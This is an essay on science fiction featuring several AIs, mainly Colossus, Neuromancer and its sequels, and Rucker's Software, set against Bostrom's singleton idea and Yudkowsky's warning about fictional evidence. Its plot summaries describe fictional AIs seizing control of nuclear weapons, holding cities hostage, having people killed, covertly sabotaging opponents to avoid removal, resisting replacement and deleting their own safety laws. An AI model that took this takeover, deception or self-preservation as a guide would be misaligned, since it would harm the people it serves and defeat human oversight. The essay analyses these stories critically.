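# Stories with several AIs: why they end in duels or mergers, and what they leave out

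## How a story with several AIs can end

Most famous stories about artificial intelligence have one AI, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films. A smaller group has two or more, and the plot depends on how they deal with each other.

In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines demand a link, fire missiles when their governments cut it, and end up ruling the world as a single system.

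In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker discovers that he is really working for an AI, Wintermute. A rich family planned Wintermute and a second AI, Neuromancer, as halves of one larger mind, but the law forbids them to join, so Wintermute hires human burglars to unite them. The burglars succeed, and the new mind spreads through the world's computer network.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) sets the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts violent crimes, against Samaritan, a rival system that tries to destroy it. In the last episode a virus wipes out both, and a copy of the Machine destroys Samaritan's last copy aboard a satellite.

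All three stories begin with two machine minds and end with one. Many others do too, which raises the questions of why this pattern is common and whether it predicts how real AI systems would behave.

### Four endings

Two questions sort these stories. How many separate decision-makers remain among the AIs, and can new ones still enter?

| Ending | What happens | AIs remaining | Can new ones enter? |
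|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | One AI destroys, disables or outlasts its rival | One | Depends on the story |
| Fusion by absorption | One AI swallows the other | One | Depends on the story |
| Fusion by union | Both AIs become something new | One | Depends on the story |
| Settlement | The AIs stay separate and a deal binds them, sometimes with an enforcer that they build together | Two or more, a fixed list | Only on the deal's terms |
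| Population | Many systems go on competing, trading and cooperating, with no final winner | Many, and the number changes | Yes |

Duels and fusions both leave one AI, so counting the AIs left at the end can't distinguish them. In a duel the other machine stops working, while in a fusion some part of it (hardware, memories, aims) keeps working inside the survivor. Roughly, a fusion is an absorption if the survivor still wants what it wanted before, and a union if it doesn't. *Neuromancer* is a fairly clear union, because the new mind is neither Wintermute nor Neuromancer. *Colossus* is harder to place. The computer announces that it has fused with Guardian, but it keeps the name Colossus, and the viewer learns little about what Guardian contributed other than missiles.

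When one AI remains, the ending is final within the story's world only if no new AI can appear; otherwise it is just the point where the author stopped. Colossus has two nuclear arsenals aimed at every country not yet under its control, so nobody is going to switch on a third computer. At the end of *Person of Interest*, the Machine goes back to watching pedestrians, and as far as the viewer can tell, anyone with enough money could start building another Samaritan.

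When several AIs remain, the ending is a settlement if they can stop new ones from appearing and a population if they can't. Suppose Colossus and Guardian had kept their own missiles and signed a treaty dividing up the planet. That would be a settlement. But if China, France and then a few corporations had switched on their own machines, and neither Colossus nor Guardian could stop them, the treaty would matter much less and the result would be a population.

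Copies of a single system also count as one AI, as do robots that a single mind controls, because they have nothing to fight or bargain over. *Untold AI*, Chris Noessel's 2018 survey of AI in film and television, lists Ultron, JARVIS and Vision in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) as an example of multiple AIs, along with *Colossus* and *Person of Interest*. The Iron Legion, a squad of armoured drones in the same film, doesn't add to the count because, as Noessel notes, JARVIS controlled them.

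Two AIs count as separate if they have either different makers or different goals. Wintermute and Neuromancer come from the same family's plan, but Wintermute has a built-in need to merge and Neuromancer tries to trap the hacker who could make it happen. Colossus and Guardian have almost the same job, but they do it for opposing states. The rule is harder to apply to copies that drift apart, because a copy becomes a second AI when it develops its own goals, and there may be no exact moment when that happens.

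### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Political theory has its own terms for who is in charge, and they don't match the four endings neatly. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. In the same essay, he used "multipolar" for a world where opposing agencies have significant powers. More generally, a multipolar world has several powerful actors, none of which controls the rest.

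Duels and fusions don't always produce singletons, so they can't be neatly separated from settlements and populations by whether the outcome is multipolar. Of the three opening stories, only the one about Colossus clearly ends with a singleton. The merged mind in *Neuromancer* doesn't obviously rule anyone, and the hacker collects his pay, finds a new girlfriend and goes back to hacking. The Machine doesn't govern either. One AI remains in each of these last two stories, but the human world around it still has many powers.

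The second half also fails, because Bostrom's singleton need not be one mind. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world whose advanced cultures had all converged on the same values. He also describes a moral code that enforces itself. People who follow it favour others who follow it, so holdouts benefit from joining, and eventually everyone has joined. Such a code is a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton while remaining almost invisible, by enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and leaving the inhabitants to pursue their own different goals.

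A settlement whose enforcer is strong enough to hold off every challenger is a singleton, even if no machine in it has been destroyed or merged. A population could live inside a singleton if the agency at the top allowed it. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. Fiction has mostly shown this ability arising from a duel or a merger, but it can arise in other ways.

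### Why anyone treats the stories as evidence

People reason about AI from stories like *Colossus* even though they know the stories are fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, found that when he brought up the subject, more than half the time the first response was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A reasonable-sounding defence of this practice is that science fiction writers have already tried to picture the future in detail, so we shouldn't throw that thinking away and start again, especially as there may not be much else to go on for systems that don't exist yet.

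In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) rejected this defence. *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the error as drawing real-world conclusions from statements invented and selected for fiction. The selection matters as much as the invention, because even if each story were plausible, the collection would still be a skewed sample. Writers and studios leave out the plausible futures that make dull stories.

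Storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) points out that hardly any film shows humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be much more likely than human heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom calls the resulting distortion good-story bias.

Yudkowsky thinks we can't simply correct for the bias in a story and keep the rest, because a story has no way to express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to choose one weapon and one outcome, and can never write "I don't know". The reader then gets a long chain of separate guesses under one short label, such as "the *Matrix*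 future", which makes the chain feel like a single idea that is either right or wrong.

He roughly measures the mistake in bits of evidence, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose a future is so specific that it takes 100 bits to pick out. Someone who begins by asking whether that future will happen has skipped about 98 bits, the evidence needed to narrow 2^100 possibilities to four. Deciding among those four is comparatively easy, because nearly all the difficulty is in finding which possibilities deserve attention. A film presents one possibility without any of that work.

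Yudkowsky argues in the essay that starting from *The Matrix* steers people towards asking who will win and who should win, and away from the variety of minds that "artificial intelligence" could cover. He also complains of journalists who ask whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as though those were the only options. "Will rival AIs fight to the end or merge?" has the same form. Anyone who asks it assumes, without argument, that there are a few AIs and not thousands, that each has a stable goal, that the contest ends, and that humans don't settle the matter first. Any of these assumptions might hold.

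The essay does leave room for treating fiction as evidence of its author's judgement. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such technology and doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky started to object that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that there was no such person. Vinge chose to write him that way, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's best forecast, and that choice deserves as much weight as Vinge's judgement does. A reader who replied to *Learning from Counterfactuals* (2020), an essay on what people can learn from events that never happened, similarly argued that fictional evidence is fine as long as nobody mixes up what it refers to. *Colossus* is evidence about D. F. Jones and his readers, and whether it is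 also evidence about computers depends on why Jones wrote it as he did.

In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai accepted that fiction can't provide much evidence but argued that it can provide insight. By this he mainly meant a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves a non-negligible probability before any evidence comes in. People gain a lot from such insights because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they can't think of every hypothesis themselves. One commenter disagreed, replying that in a sane world new hypotheses would come from serious analysis of what could happen, not from asking which weakly plausible setting would make an entertaining story.

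Dai's defence seems right to me for a single story but weak for a pattern. In 1966, it was worth having the hypothesis that two enemy defence computers might prefer each other's company to their owners'. But the tenth story in which the machines merge adds no new hypothesis, and if all ten leave out populations, a reader who gets hypotheses from fiction won't get one about populations.

### Two explanations for the pattern

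Suppose, then, that stories with several AIs do tend to finish with one. Either of two explanations could account for it.

One explanation is that drama needs such endings, because readers want a story to resolve the questions it raises. With two rival machines, the question is which will win. A duel settles it, and a merger settles it in an unexpected way. With a whole population of AIs, it is never settled, because next year there will be new systems and new deals. On this view, the pattern comes from good-story bias and would look the same whatever real AIs were going to do.

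The other explanation is that writers have noticed something true about rival powers. Bostrom's work supports this view, though it concerns the future of civilisation, not fiction. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Social organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and a singleton would continue that trend. An agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war, so support for a single authority may build, especially after a catastrophe, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. A singleton with good enough surveillance might also last for ever, whereas a multipolar world can always change into something else. He concedes that some technologies,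 such as cryptography, work against a singleton, and that creating one by force in a multipolar world could be costly and dangerous.

How much the pattern counts as evidence about real AIs depends on how much writers' endings would change if real rivals didn't tend towards one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers would end 90% of these stories with one AI if real rivals do tend towards one, and 80% if they don't, because that ending is more dramatic. One such story then favours the "tends towards one" view by 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which moves a person from 50% confidence to about 53%. Fifty such stories, treated as independent observations, would raise the odds to roughly 360 to 1. That would be far too confident, because writers read each other and work under the same pressure to finish, so fifty stories may carry little more information than a handful.

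Both explanations can be partly right, but they make different predictions. If the pattern exists because it makes good drama, it should be strongest where an ending matters most, as in a film or a series finale, and weaker in sequels and long series, where the author needs the conflict to resume. If writers have noticed something true, the pattern should also appear where there is no audience to satisfy, such as in the mathematics of bargaining between agents with conflicting goals.

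## Cold War computers that find each other, 1950 to 1977

The first well-known story with several AIs ends in neither a duel nor a merger. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, four giant computers run the world economy, and there are still four at the end.

The year is 2052. A world government has divided the Earth into four regions, and a supercomputer called a Machine manages each region's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have begun to make mistakes. He questions the four regional Vice Co-ordinators and finds that the mistakes have hurt particular people and companies, all linked to an anti-Machine group called the Society for Humanity. Byerley assumes that these people are disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the group. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist,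 tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Machines have stretched the law to cover humanity as a whole. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they arrange small setbacks for anyone who might remove them and keep quiet about it to avoid provoking resistance.

None of the four Machines tries to beat or join with the others. They don't negotiate either, because they all follow the same law and interpret it the same way. The ending is closest to a settlement, with a built-in rule in place of a treaty. The Machines are arguably also a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since together they steer the whole world and protect their own position.

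The ending isn't very dramatic. Asimov tells the story through conversations between people, and the Machines stay offstage. The film *I, Robot* (2004) borrowed the idea but replaced the four Machines with one, VIKI, which the heroes could fight and destroy.

Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), which he expanded from a 1956 novella, has a duel between two computers. After a third world war, an organisation called Unity runs the planet with the help of a series of computers. Vulcan 3 is the newest, but its predecessor, Vulcan 2, still works and fears being replaced. Vulcan 2 secretly founds a revolutionary movement, the Healers, to overthrow its successor. It also advises Unity's managing director, Jason Dill, to keep all news of the Healers from Vulcan 3, in case Vulcan 3 has them killed. Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data and builds killer androids. People do much of the fighting.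 By the end, an attack has damaged Vulcan 2, Dill is dead, human rebels have destroyed Vulcan 3, and neither computer is in charge.

### How Colossus meets Guardian

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) puts two computers on opposite sides of the Cold War. They discover each other and then merge, in roughly the same steps in the novel and the 1970 film.

Charles Forbin, who leads the American project, has built Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains so that nobody can reach it to switch it off. Soon after he activates it in the film, Colossus displays "There is another system" and gives the location. The CIA had noticed a large Soviet defence project but didn't know what it was. Forbin can't explain how Colossus found out, so he runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds of processor time. It finishes in 6.45 seconds, and he tells the president that the computer's power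 has grown about 200-fold. In *Colossus and the Singularity*, a long commentary with much of the film's dialogue, Fehlinger (2001) infers that Colossus must be rewriting its own software, because it can't yet alter its hardware.

Colossus then orders its operators to link it to the other system. They suspect a practical joke, refuse, wait half an hour, and laugh with relief when nothing happens. Colossus gets the link anyway, because Forbin persuades the president that the United States will learn a lot about the Soviet machine by listening in, and the Soviets agree to the connection. In the novel, Guardian has made the same request to its builders.

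The machines have no common language, so Colossus starts with the multiplication table, which any computer can check. It reaches calculus in less than an hour and then goes beyond anything its human readers can follow. Forbin finds a new statement about gravitation in the printout. The same thing happens in the novel. In a passage that Probesearch quotes, the mathematician Fisher adds Colossus to a short list of names that includes Newton and Einstein.

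Guardian replies with the same sequence from the beginning. Colossus slows down until Guardian catches up, and then the two screens show the same formulas at the same time. When the formulas stop, Colossus announces an "intersystem language", and the screens flash dense blocks of text.

The head of the CIA reports that Guardian has a similar layout to Colossus but isn't concentrated in one place, according to the dialogue transcribed in *Colossus*, on Polster and Ross's website about mathematics in films. Forbin jokes that Colossus must be sending Guardian back to school. The difference in design causes no trouble in the film, though the AI researcher David Pynadath remarks in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) that it might seem like an obstacle to communication, let alone cooperation.

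Both governments come to fear that the computers are trading defence secrets, and they agree to cut the link at the same moment. The machines demand it back, and the president refuses. Colossus fires a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. Each machine is holding the other's country hostage to get the link restored, and neither is attacking the other, although the launches would look on radar like the start of a third world war.

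In the film, the Americans restore their side of the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets are too slow, and the other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite. In the novel, both machines refuse to intercept the missiles until the leaders give in. The machines then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

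Forbin meets his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, in Rome to plan a way of regaining control. The machines find out, threaten Moscow to make Soviet agents kill Kuprin, and put Forbin under constant surveillance. After Forbin's staff build Colossus a voice, it announces that it and Guardian have become one. It orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control, and they use this work as cover for disarming the warheads. Colossus notices, and during a worldwide broadcast as "World Control" it blows up two missiles in their silos, one American and one Soviet.

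### What happens to Guardian

Writers on the film disagree about Guardian's fate. In *The Forbin Project*, a synopsis from the film channel TCM, the computers are "now working together", and a University of Sydney (2022) review calls them a tag-team. In SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, they form an alliance and end up as a single entity. In *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, the American computer destroys the Soviet one shortly after their data banks merge.

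The film's dialogue makes clear that Colossus and Guardian merge. In the detailed account by Sci Fi Film Fiesta (2020), the new voice declares that the two are "one" and speak with "the voice of unity". "Alliance" is a fair word for their relationship when they fire the missiles, but not at the end. Colossus deceives people elsewhere in the film, so it could have killed Guardian and be lying about it, but no scene suggests this. My guess is that Guardian just stops speaking separately, which a viewer could easily mistake for death.

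The film therefore ends in a fusion, but it is harder to tell whether the two machines unite as equals or Colossus absorbs Guardian. Fehlinger compares them to the paired hemispheres of a brain, which suggests a union. So does the name Unity, which the merged machine gives itself according to *Overview — Colossus* (2019), from Sci-fi interfaces, the website of Chris Noessel, who compiled the *Untold AI* survey. But a companion piece on the site, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, points out that the merged machine still uses the Colossus logo when it addresses the world. The machine also has Guardian's designer killed as redundant and keeps Colossus's designer alive.

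Both machines had the job of preventing war from the start, so the survivor's keeping that goal does little to show whether one absorbed the other or the two united. When two AIs begin with the same goal, only the other things that survive can distinguish absorption from union. Here, the logo and the choice of engineer suggest absorption.

The novel also ends in a fusion. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, writes that the computers "link themselves into a supermachine", and Jones's second book treats Guardian as integrated with Colossus. The name Colossus dominates even more clearly here. Colossus announces control of the world and orders a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight (Crete in the film). When Americans tamper with their warheads, it punishes them by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and he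 answers "Never!" in both versions, but the novel then closes on "Never?"

### Does the unity last?

In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, the computer on the Isle of Wight has replaced the original and abolished war and poverty. Some people worship it. Others, including Forbin's wife, plot against it. They receive by radio from Mars a mathematical problem that will cripple Colossus when someone feeds it in. Forbin joins the plot, and it works. He learns only afterward that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians, who are now on their way.

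In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians turn out to be the living moons Phobos and Deimos. They want half the Earth's oxygen to protect them from radiation, and taking it would kill about a quarter of humanity. Forbin's colleague Blake restarts the old Colossus in Colorado, hoping it will fight them. It calculates that humans will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun expands, and decides to let the Martians have the oxygen. Forbin dies destroying their collecting machine with a battleship. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a smaller collector that will take the oxygen slowly, in return for a home for humans on Mars in the distant future.

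The union of Colossus and Guardian lasts, in that Guardian never breaks away, but the conflict doesn't stay settled. The first book ends with one machine in control of every missile on Earth, so to write a second, Jones had to find a rival on another planet. The third book reaches a negotiated deal between separate powers. This isn't a settlement between AIs, because the Martians are alive, although Dellinger finds their logic as machinelike as that of Colossus. Still, the trilogy fits the dramatic explanation, which predicts a weaker pattern in sequels, though a single trilogy is weak evidence.

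### AM

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in 1967, a year after Jones's novel. In it, the Cold War turned into a world war too complicated for people to manage, so the Americans, the Russians and the Chinese each built a vast underground computer called AM. AM then woke up, linked its parts together, and killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. The letters first stood for "Allied Mastercomputer", but by the time of the story they mean that the machine exists, as in "I think, therefore I am".

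Ellison covers the merger in a few lines of backstory. He describes no first contact or exchange of mathematics, and because all three machines have the same name, the reader can't tell what each contributed. The account is too sketchy to classify the merger as an absorption or a union. The story is about what AM does to its prisoners. AM hates humans because they gave it a mind and nothing to use it for except war.

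In both Jones's and Ellison's stories, the computer pursues the purpose its builders gave it further than they wanted. Colossus had orders to prevent war, and it does so by ruling everyone. AM's job was to kill people, and it has killed almost everyone.

### How much does the Cold War explain?

The obvious explanation for these plots is that they copy the standoff between the superpowers. Sci Fi Film Fiesta describes the film as "firmly rooted in the Cold War paranoia of the time", which is hard to dispute. The four earliest stories can be compared on the points relevant to this explanation.

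| Story | Machines | Whom they serve | Their job | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Four | One world government | Running the economy | Closest to a settlement |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) | Two | One world government | Governing | Duel |
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | Two | Two hostile states | Nuclear defence | Fusion |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Three | Three hostile states | Fighting a world war | Fusion |

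The Cold War explains the set-up of the last two stories very well. Each hostile camp has one machine, although Britain and France, which also had nuclear weapons by 1960, have none in either story. The Cold War also explains the machines' power, because a computer that controls a nuclear arsenal can start giving orders almost immediately, whereas one that ran the railways would need years to take over the world.

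The Cold War setting explains why nobody can turn Colossus off. Pynadath contrasts it with HAL 9000, which comes from a space programme and whose higher functions an astronaut can shut down. Colossus comes from a military programme, and its builders made it impenetrable because they feared Soviet sabotage, which also left them with no way in.

The set-up also includes a shared enemy. Colossus and Guardian have more in common with each other than with the people who keep trying to disconnect them. Once the machines have joined, the American and Soviet governments also unite against a common enemy and work together on the plan to disarm the missiles.

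The University of Southern California essay also suggests fear of computer networks as a source. The film reached cinemas a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The timing may help explain how audiences reacted, but it can't explain the plot, because Jones had already written about the computers linking up in 1966, three years before the ARPANET connection.

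The Cold War does much less to explain the endings. In 1966, fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. A story that copied this would end in a stalemate or a settlement, with Colossus and Guardian watching each other for decades and perhaps agreeing on a hotline. The merger looks more like the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put atomic energy under a single international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. The real standoff also avoided nuclear war without a machine to prevent it. Noessel credits public education, patient diplomacy and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false.

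Asimov's story also counts against the explanation, because it shows that living through the Cold War was not enough to make a writer choose a duel or a merger. By June 1950, the Berlin blockade had ended and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Asimov was writing under the same threat as Jones, but his four machines leave each other alone.

Asimov's story leaves out everything that drives the later plots. His Machines run the economy under a world government, while the later computers control missiles for rival states. The story therefore counts against a simple link between date and ending, but a defender of the Cold War reading could still argue that superpower rivalry plays some role. Asimov's story also shows that machines can agree without merging, since his Machines agree at least as closely as Colossus and Guardian do and stay separate. Colossus and Guardian could also have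 kept the link open and coordinated as two machines. A reader can supply a reason why they merged (merging makes it harder for the two governments to play them off against each other), but the plot would work without one.

Fehlinger sets the Cold War aside and reads the film literally, as a story about a machine that uses each improvement to itself to make the next. On this reading, either computer would eventually have outgrown human control on its own, and Colossus got there first perhaps only because its builders switched it on first. This is close to Bostrom's argument about a decisive technological lead, and it supports the idea that writers had noticed something real about rival powers. But if Fehlinger is right, the merger isn't what puts a machine in charge of the world, since Colossus might have taken control without Guardian.

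The wish to surprise readers may explain these endings better than the rivalry between the superpowers does. In the two stories where the builders are enemies, their machines join together, and the only machines that fight each other, in *Vulcan's Hammer*, belong to the same government. A reader in 1966 would have expected an American computer and a Soviet computer to go to war, so having them side with each other was the more interesting choice.

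## Neuromancer's merger and its break-up in the sequels, 1982 to 1988

Colossus and Guardian both want to merge, and only people object. In Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* (1982), reissued with its three sequels as *The Ware Tetralogy* (2010), other machines object to merging and fight a war over it.

The novel takes place around 2020. Robots called boppers live in Disky, a city on the Moon with no government. Their designer, Cobb Anderson, had concluded that nobody could write a program as intelligent as a person, so he let simple programs compete, mutate and combine until some of them became intelligent. The boppers still compete. Each one lasts ten months, and in that time it has to earn enough parts to build a copy of itself, or it dies for good. In 2001 a bopper called Ralph Numbers worked out how to delete Asimov's laws from his own program and taught the others to do the same. Unlike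 Asimov's four Machines, the boppers share no laws and agree about very little.

Disky is home to many separate boppers, but ten or fifteen very large ones threaten to end that by growing and absorbing the rest. One of the large boppers is a museum, one runs an organ farm, and one, GAX, is a chip factory the size of a city block. GAX persuades one of his skilled designers to copy his mind into the factory and let GAX control his body remotely. With the designer's skills, GAX no longer needs the other workers, so he locks them out. They can get back in only by letting GAX absorb them too. The designer may have chosen freely, but his choice leaves the other workers with much worse options.

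Some characters do want to merge. Ralph considers an offer from the museum because it would free him from the ten-month scramble for parts. Mr. Frostee, a large bopper who lives on Earth in a refrigerated ice-cream truck, says that simple beings have always merged into higher ones and that a single great mind is inevitable. Cobb comes to agree after the boppers cut up his brain and run a copy of his mind in the truck. He thinks the resistance to merging comes from cultural conditioning.

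The small boppers don't object to sharing their minds. Two of them can "conjugate", linking their processors completely for a while and then separating, and Ralph has done this several times with a friend. But Wagstaff, a digging robot who helps lead the revolt, expects the big boppers to absorb everyone else permanently.

Cobb's experience suggests that Wagstaff is right to worry. Mr. Frostee promises him free will and says he couldn't remove it anyway, because a human mind doesn't work with parts taken out. When Mr. Frostee learns that Cobb's young friend Sta-Hi has blown up GAX, he wants Sta-Hi dead. Cobb refuses, so Mr. Frostee disconnects him from the robot body they share and picks up the knife himself. Cobb can still think freely, but he has no say when they disagree about something important.

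The small boppers win the war. Their best opportunity comes from a rule Cobb built in, which requires every bopper, however large, to have its memory wiped every ten months and start again on new hardware. The workers storm GAX while he is switching to his new hardware. By the end they have smashed most of the museum, and Disky has gone back to anarchy. Mr. Frostee still calls the final union inevitable moments before his cooling fails.

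The attempted absorption fails and the population survives. But by the start of the sequel, *Wetware* (1988), set in 2030, humans have invaded Disky, renamed it Einstein and driven the boppers underground.

### What keeps Wintermute and Neuromancer apart

Rucker explains where his robots came from, but Gibson deliberately leaves unclear how Wintermute was programmed, as the web essay *Software: A.I.* points out. Gibson is much more precise about what the two AIs in *Neuromancer* (1984) can do and what keeps them apart.

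*Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker, effecting change in the world outside* (Pasanek, 2015), an entry in a database of metaphors for the mind, quotes the passage that compares the two AIs. The title describes Wintermute, whereas Neuromancer "was personality" and "was immortality". Wintermute can plan a burglary across several countries and into orbit, but it is bad at being a person or making one. It talks to Case, the hacker, in the form of people he knows. To lead the burglars, it builds a new personality, Armitage, in a catatonic soldier, but Armitage breaks down before the job is finished. Neuromancer can copy people so well that the copies go on living. It keeps a copy of Linda Lee, Case's murdered girlfriend, on a simulated beach.

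The legal barrier is the Turing police, an international force named after the mathematician Alan Turing. A recording of a dead hacker tells Case that the police will wipe any AI that starts making itself smarter. Turing agents arrest Case, and Wintermute kills them.

There is also a technical barrier. Case has to break through the defensive software around the AIs while someone gives a password to a terminal in the home of the Tessier-Ashpools, the family that owns them. Wintermute's makers designed its hardware so that it can't know the password, even if someone tells it the word. It therefore has to hire people to break in.

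### Why one AI wants the merger and the other doesn't

Wintermute wants to merge because Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned both AIs, gave it that compulsion. She imagined the family living in partnership with the machines and leaving its business decisions to them. Her husband killed her because he couldn't accept where she was taking the family. Wintermute is doing what she wanted, so Yadav's (2023) claim in *Cyberpunk's not dead* that it acts against its creators' wishes is true only of the relatives who outlived her. The critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1995), in *Antimancer*, treats the merged mind as her work of art, with every other character as a working part of it.

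Wintermute doesn't know any of this. It tells Case that it is under a compulsion it can't explain, and knows only that it will be part of something bigger. Mr. Frostee at least has an argument for merging, though a bad one.

Neuromancer has no such compulsion, and it could lose the personality it already has and the dead people it keeps. It resists mainly by trapping Case on the beach with Linda while his body lies close to death, and inviting him to stay. Nobody would finish the break-in if he stayed, but he goes back.

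Up to this point, the reader could easily expect a duel. In Sacramento State's *Neuromancer*, a page-by-page outline of the novel, Case tells 3Jane, the Tessier-Ashpool heir, that the two AIs are about to "go at each other". 3Jane knows the password, and Case urges her to give it up because, although he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, at least something will change. She does, and the AIs merge without discussing terms and without Neuromancer's agreement.

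### What the merged mind says it is

The new mind tells Case that it is the matrix, the shared virtual space containing all the world's computer data. He asks whether it is running the world now, or is God, and it answers that things aren't different. It pays the burglars what Wintermute promised them. It also says that it talks to its own kind. It has already found one, in signals from the Centauri star system that people recorded in the 1970s but could not recognize.

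Summaries of the novel differ on whether the merged mind has found another intelligence. *The Neuromancer Trilogy by William Gibson* (Brigg, 2022) states that it has, while the study guide SuperSummary says only that it thinks it has detected a message. Either way, the merged mind starts looking for another AI soon after the merger. D. F. Jones did not give Colossus a rival, from Mars, until a sequel. Gibson gives the merged mind a counterpart within a few pages, though at this stage nothing suggests that it is hostile.

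The merger may not be complete, either. On the last page, Case sees three figures far off in the matrix: Linda, himself, and the boy whose form Neuromancer took on the beach. SuperSummary takes the boy to be the merged mind. Gibson doesn't settle the point, but the boy has Neuromancer's looks and companions, so part of Neuromancer may have entered the merger unchanged.

According to the William Gibson Wiki, Gibson added Neuromancer's closing sentence, "He never saw Molly again", at the last minute to stop himself from writing a sequel. Two years later he published one, and Molly, Case's partner in the burglary, returns in the third book.

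### The split

*Count Zero* (1986) opens seven years after the merger. Hackers now meet beings in the matrix that present themselves as loa, Vodou spirits such as Legba, Danbala and Baron Samedi. Believers treat these beings as gods but are equally happy to describe them as software. One believer, Lucas, tells the young hacker Bobby Newmark to think of a possessed woman as a computer and of Danbala as a program that runs on her.

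The loa make deals with people and protect those who serve them. They gave a scientist the ideas behind his revolutionary biological chips, and in return he put a device in his daughter Angie's head so that they could speak and act through her. When Josef Virek, a very rich man whose body survives only in vats, tries to escape into the matrix and become immortal, Baron Samedi, one of the loa, kills him.

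Another fragment wants no part in this. It controls a many-armed machine in an abandoned orbital station that once held the Tessier-Ashpools' computers. The machine picks pieces out of the family's floating rubbish and arranges them in boxes, which art dealers on Earth mistake for the work of a human artist. The fragment tells a visitor that it was once everywhere, that this bright time ended, and that its other selves now plot with people who take them for gods.

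The loa and the boxmaker share an origin, but they count as separate AIs because they want different things. No one is in charge of them and deals are still being made at the end, so *Count Zero* ends with a population of AIs rather than a merger like *Neuromancer*'s.

Csicsery-Ronay points out that *Count Zero* doesn't explain why the merged mind broke up, and he doesn't think it needs to. Gibson supplied an explanation in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). A loa called Mamman Brigitte tells Angie that for a moment there was one consciousness, but there was also another. Once the first knew the other, which is the intelligence from Centauri, its centre failed and the pieces rushed apart. Each piece looked for a form, and of everything that humans had stored in the matrix, Vodou suited them best. Yadav reads the trilogy in much the same way, with the merged mind disappearing after contact with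 an intelligence from another planet.

How the meeting caused the break-up is left unexplained. Brigitte can't describe it, because only the merged mind knew the Centauri mind, and the merged mind no longer exists. The Centauri mind might have attacked it, or perhaps a mind that had thought it was everything couldn't stay whole once it met something else. Either way, the cause of the break-up is already present in the last pages of *Neuromancer*. At the end of the third book, digital copies of Angie, Bobby and a few companions set off to meet the Centauri mind.

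### Csicsery-Ronay's case that the break-up fails

Csicsery-Ronay argues that the split is part of Gibson's deliberate attempt to undo the first novel, and calls *Count Zero* "penance for *Neuromancer*". Gibson had meant readers to be uneasy about people who lose themselves in machines, but he made the experience so exciting that readers wanted to join in. So in the sequel he replaced fusion with dispersion wherever he could.

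The characters change to match. Marly, an art expert who knows almost nothing about computers, replaces Case, who despises his own body. The loa take over Wintermute's role, but they depend more on people than it did and are readier to help them. The boxmaker takes over Neuromancer's role, but it makes single objects that nobody can reproduce, whereas Neuromancer could copy people without limit.

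The structure also changes, from one hacker moving towards one event in *Neuromancer* to three plots in *Count Zero*. One of these, Marly's search for the boxmaker, has almost no causal connection with the other two. Csicsery-Ronay compares this to a collage, whose pieces sit side by side without blending. He thinks the gaps are there to give people room to negotiate with the machines, whereas Case could only carry out a plan.

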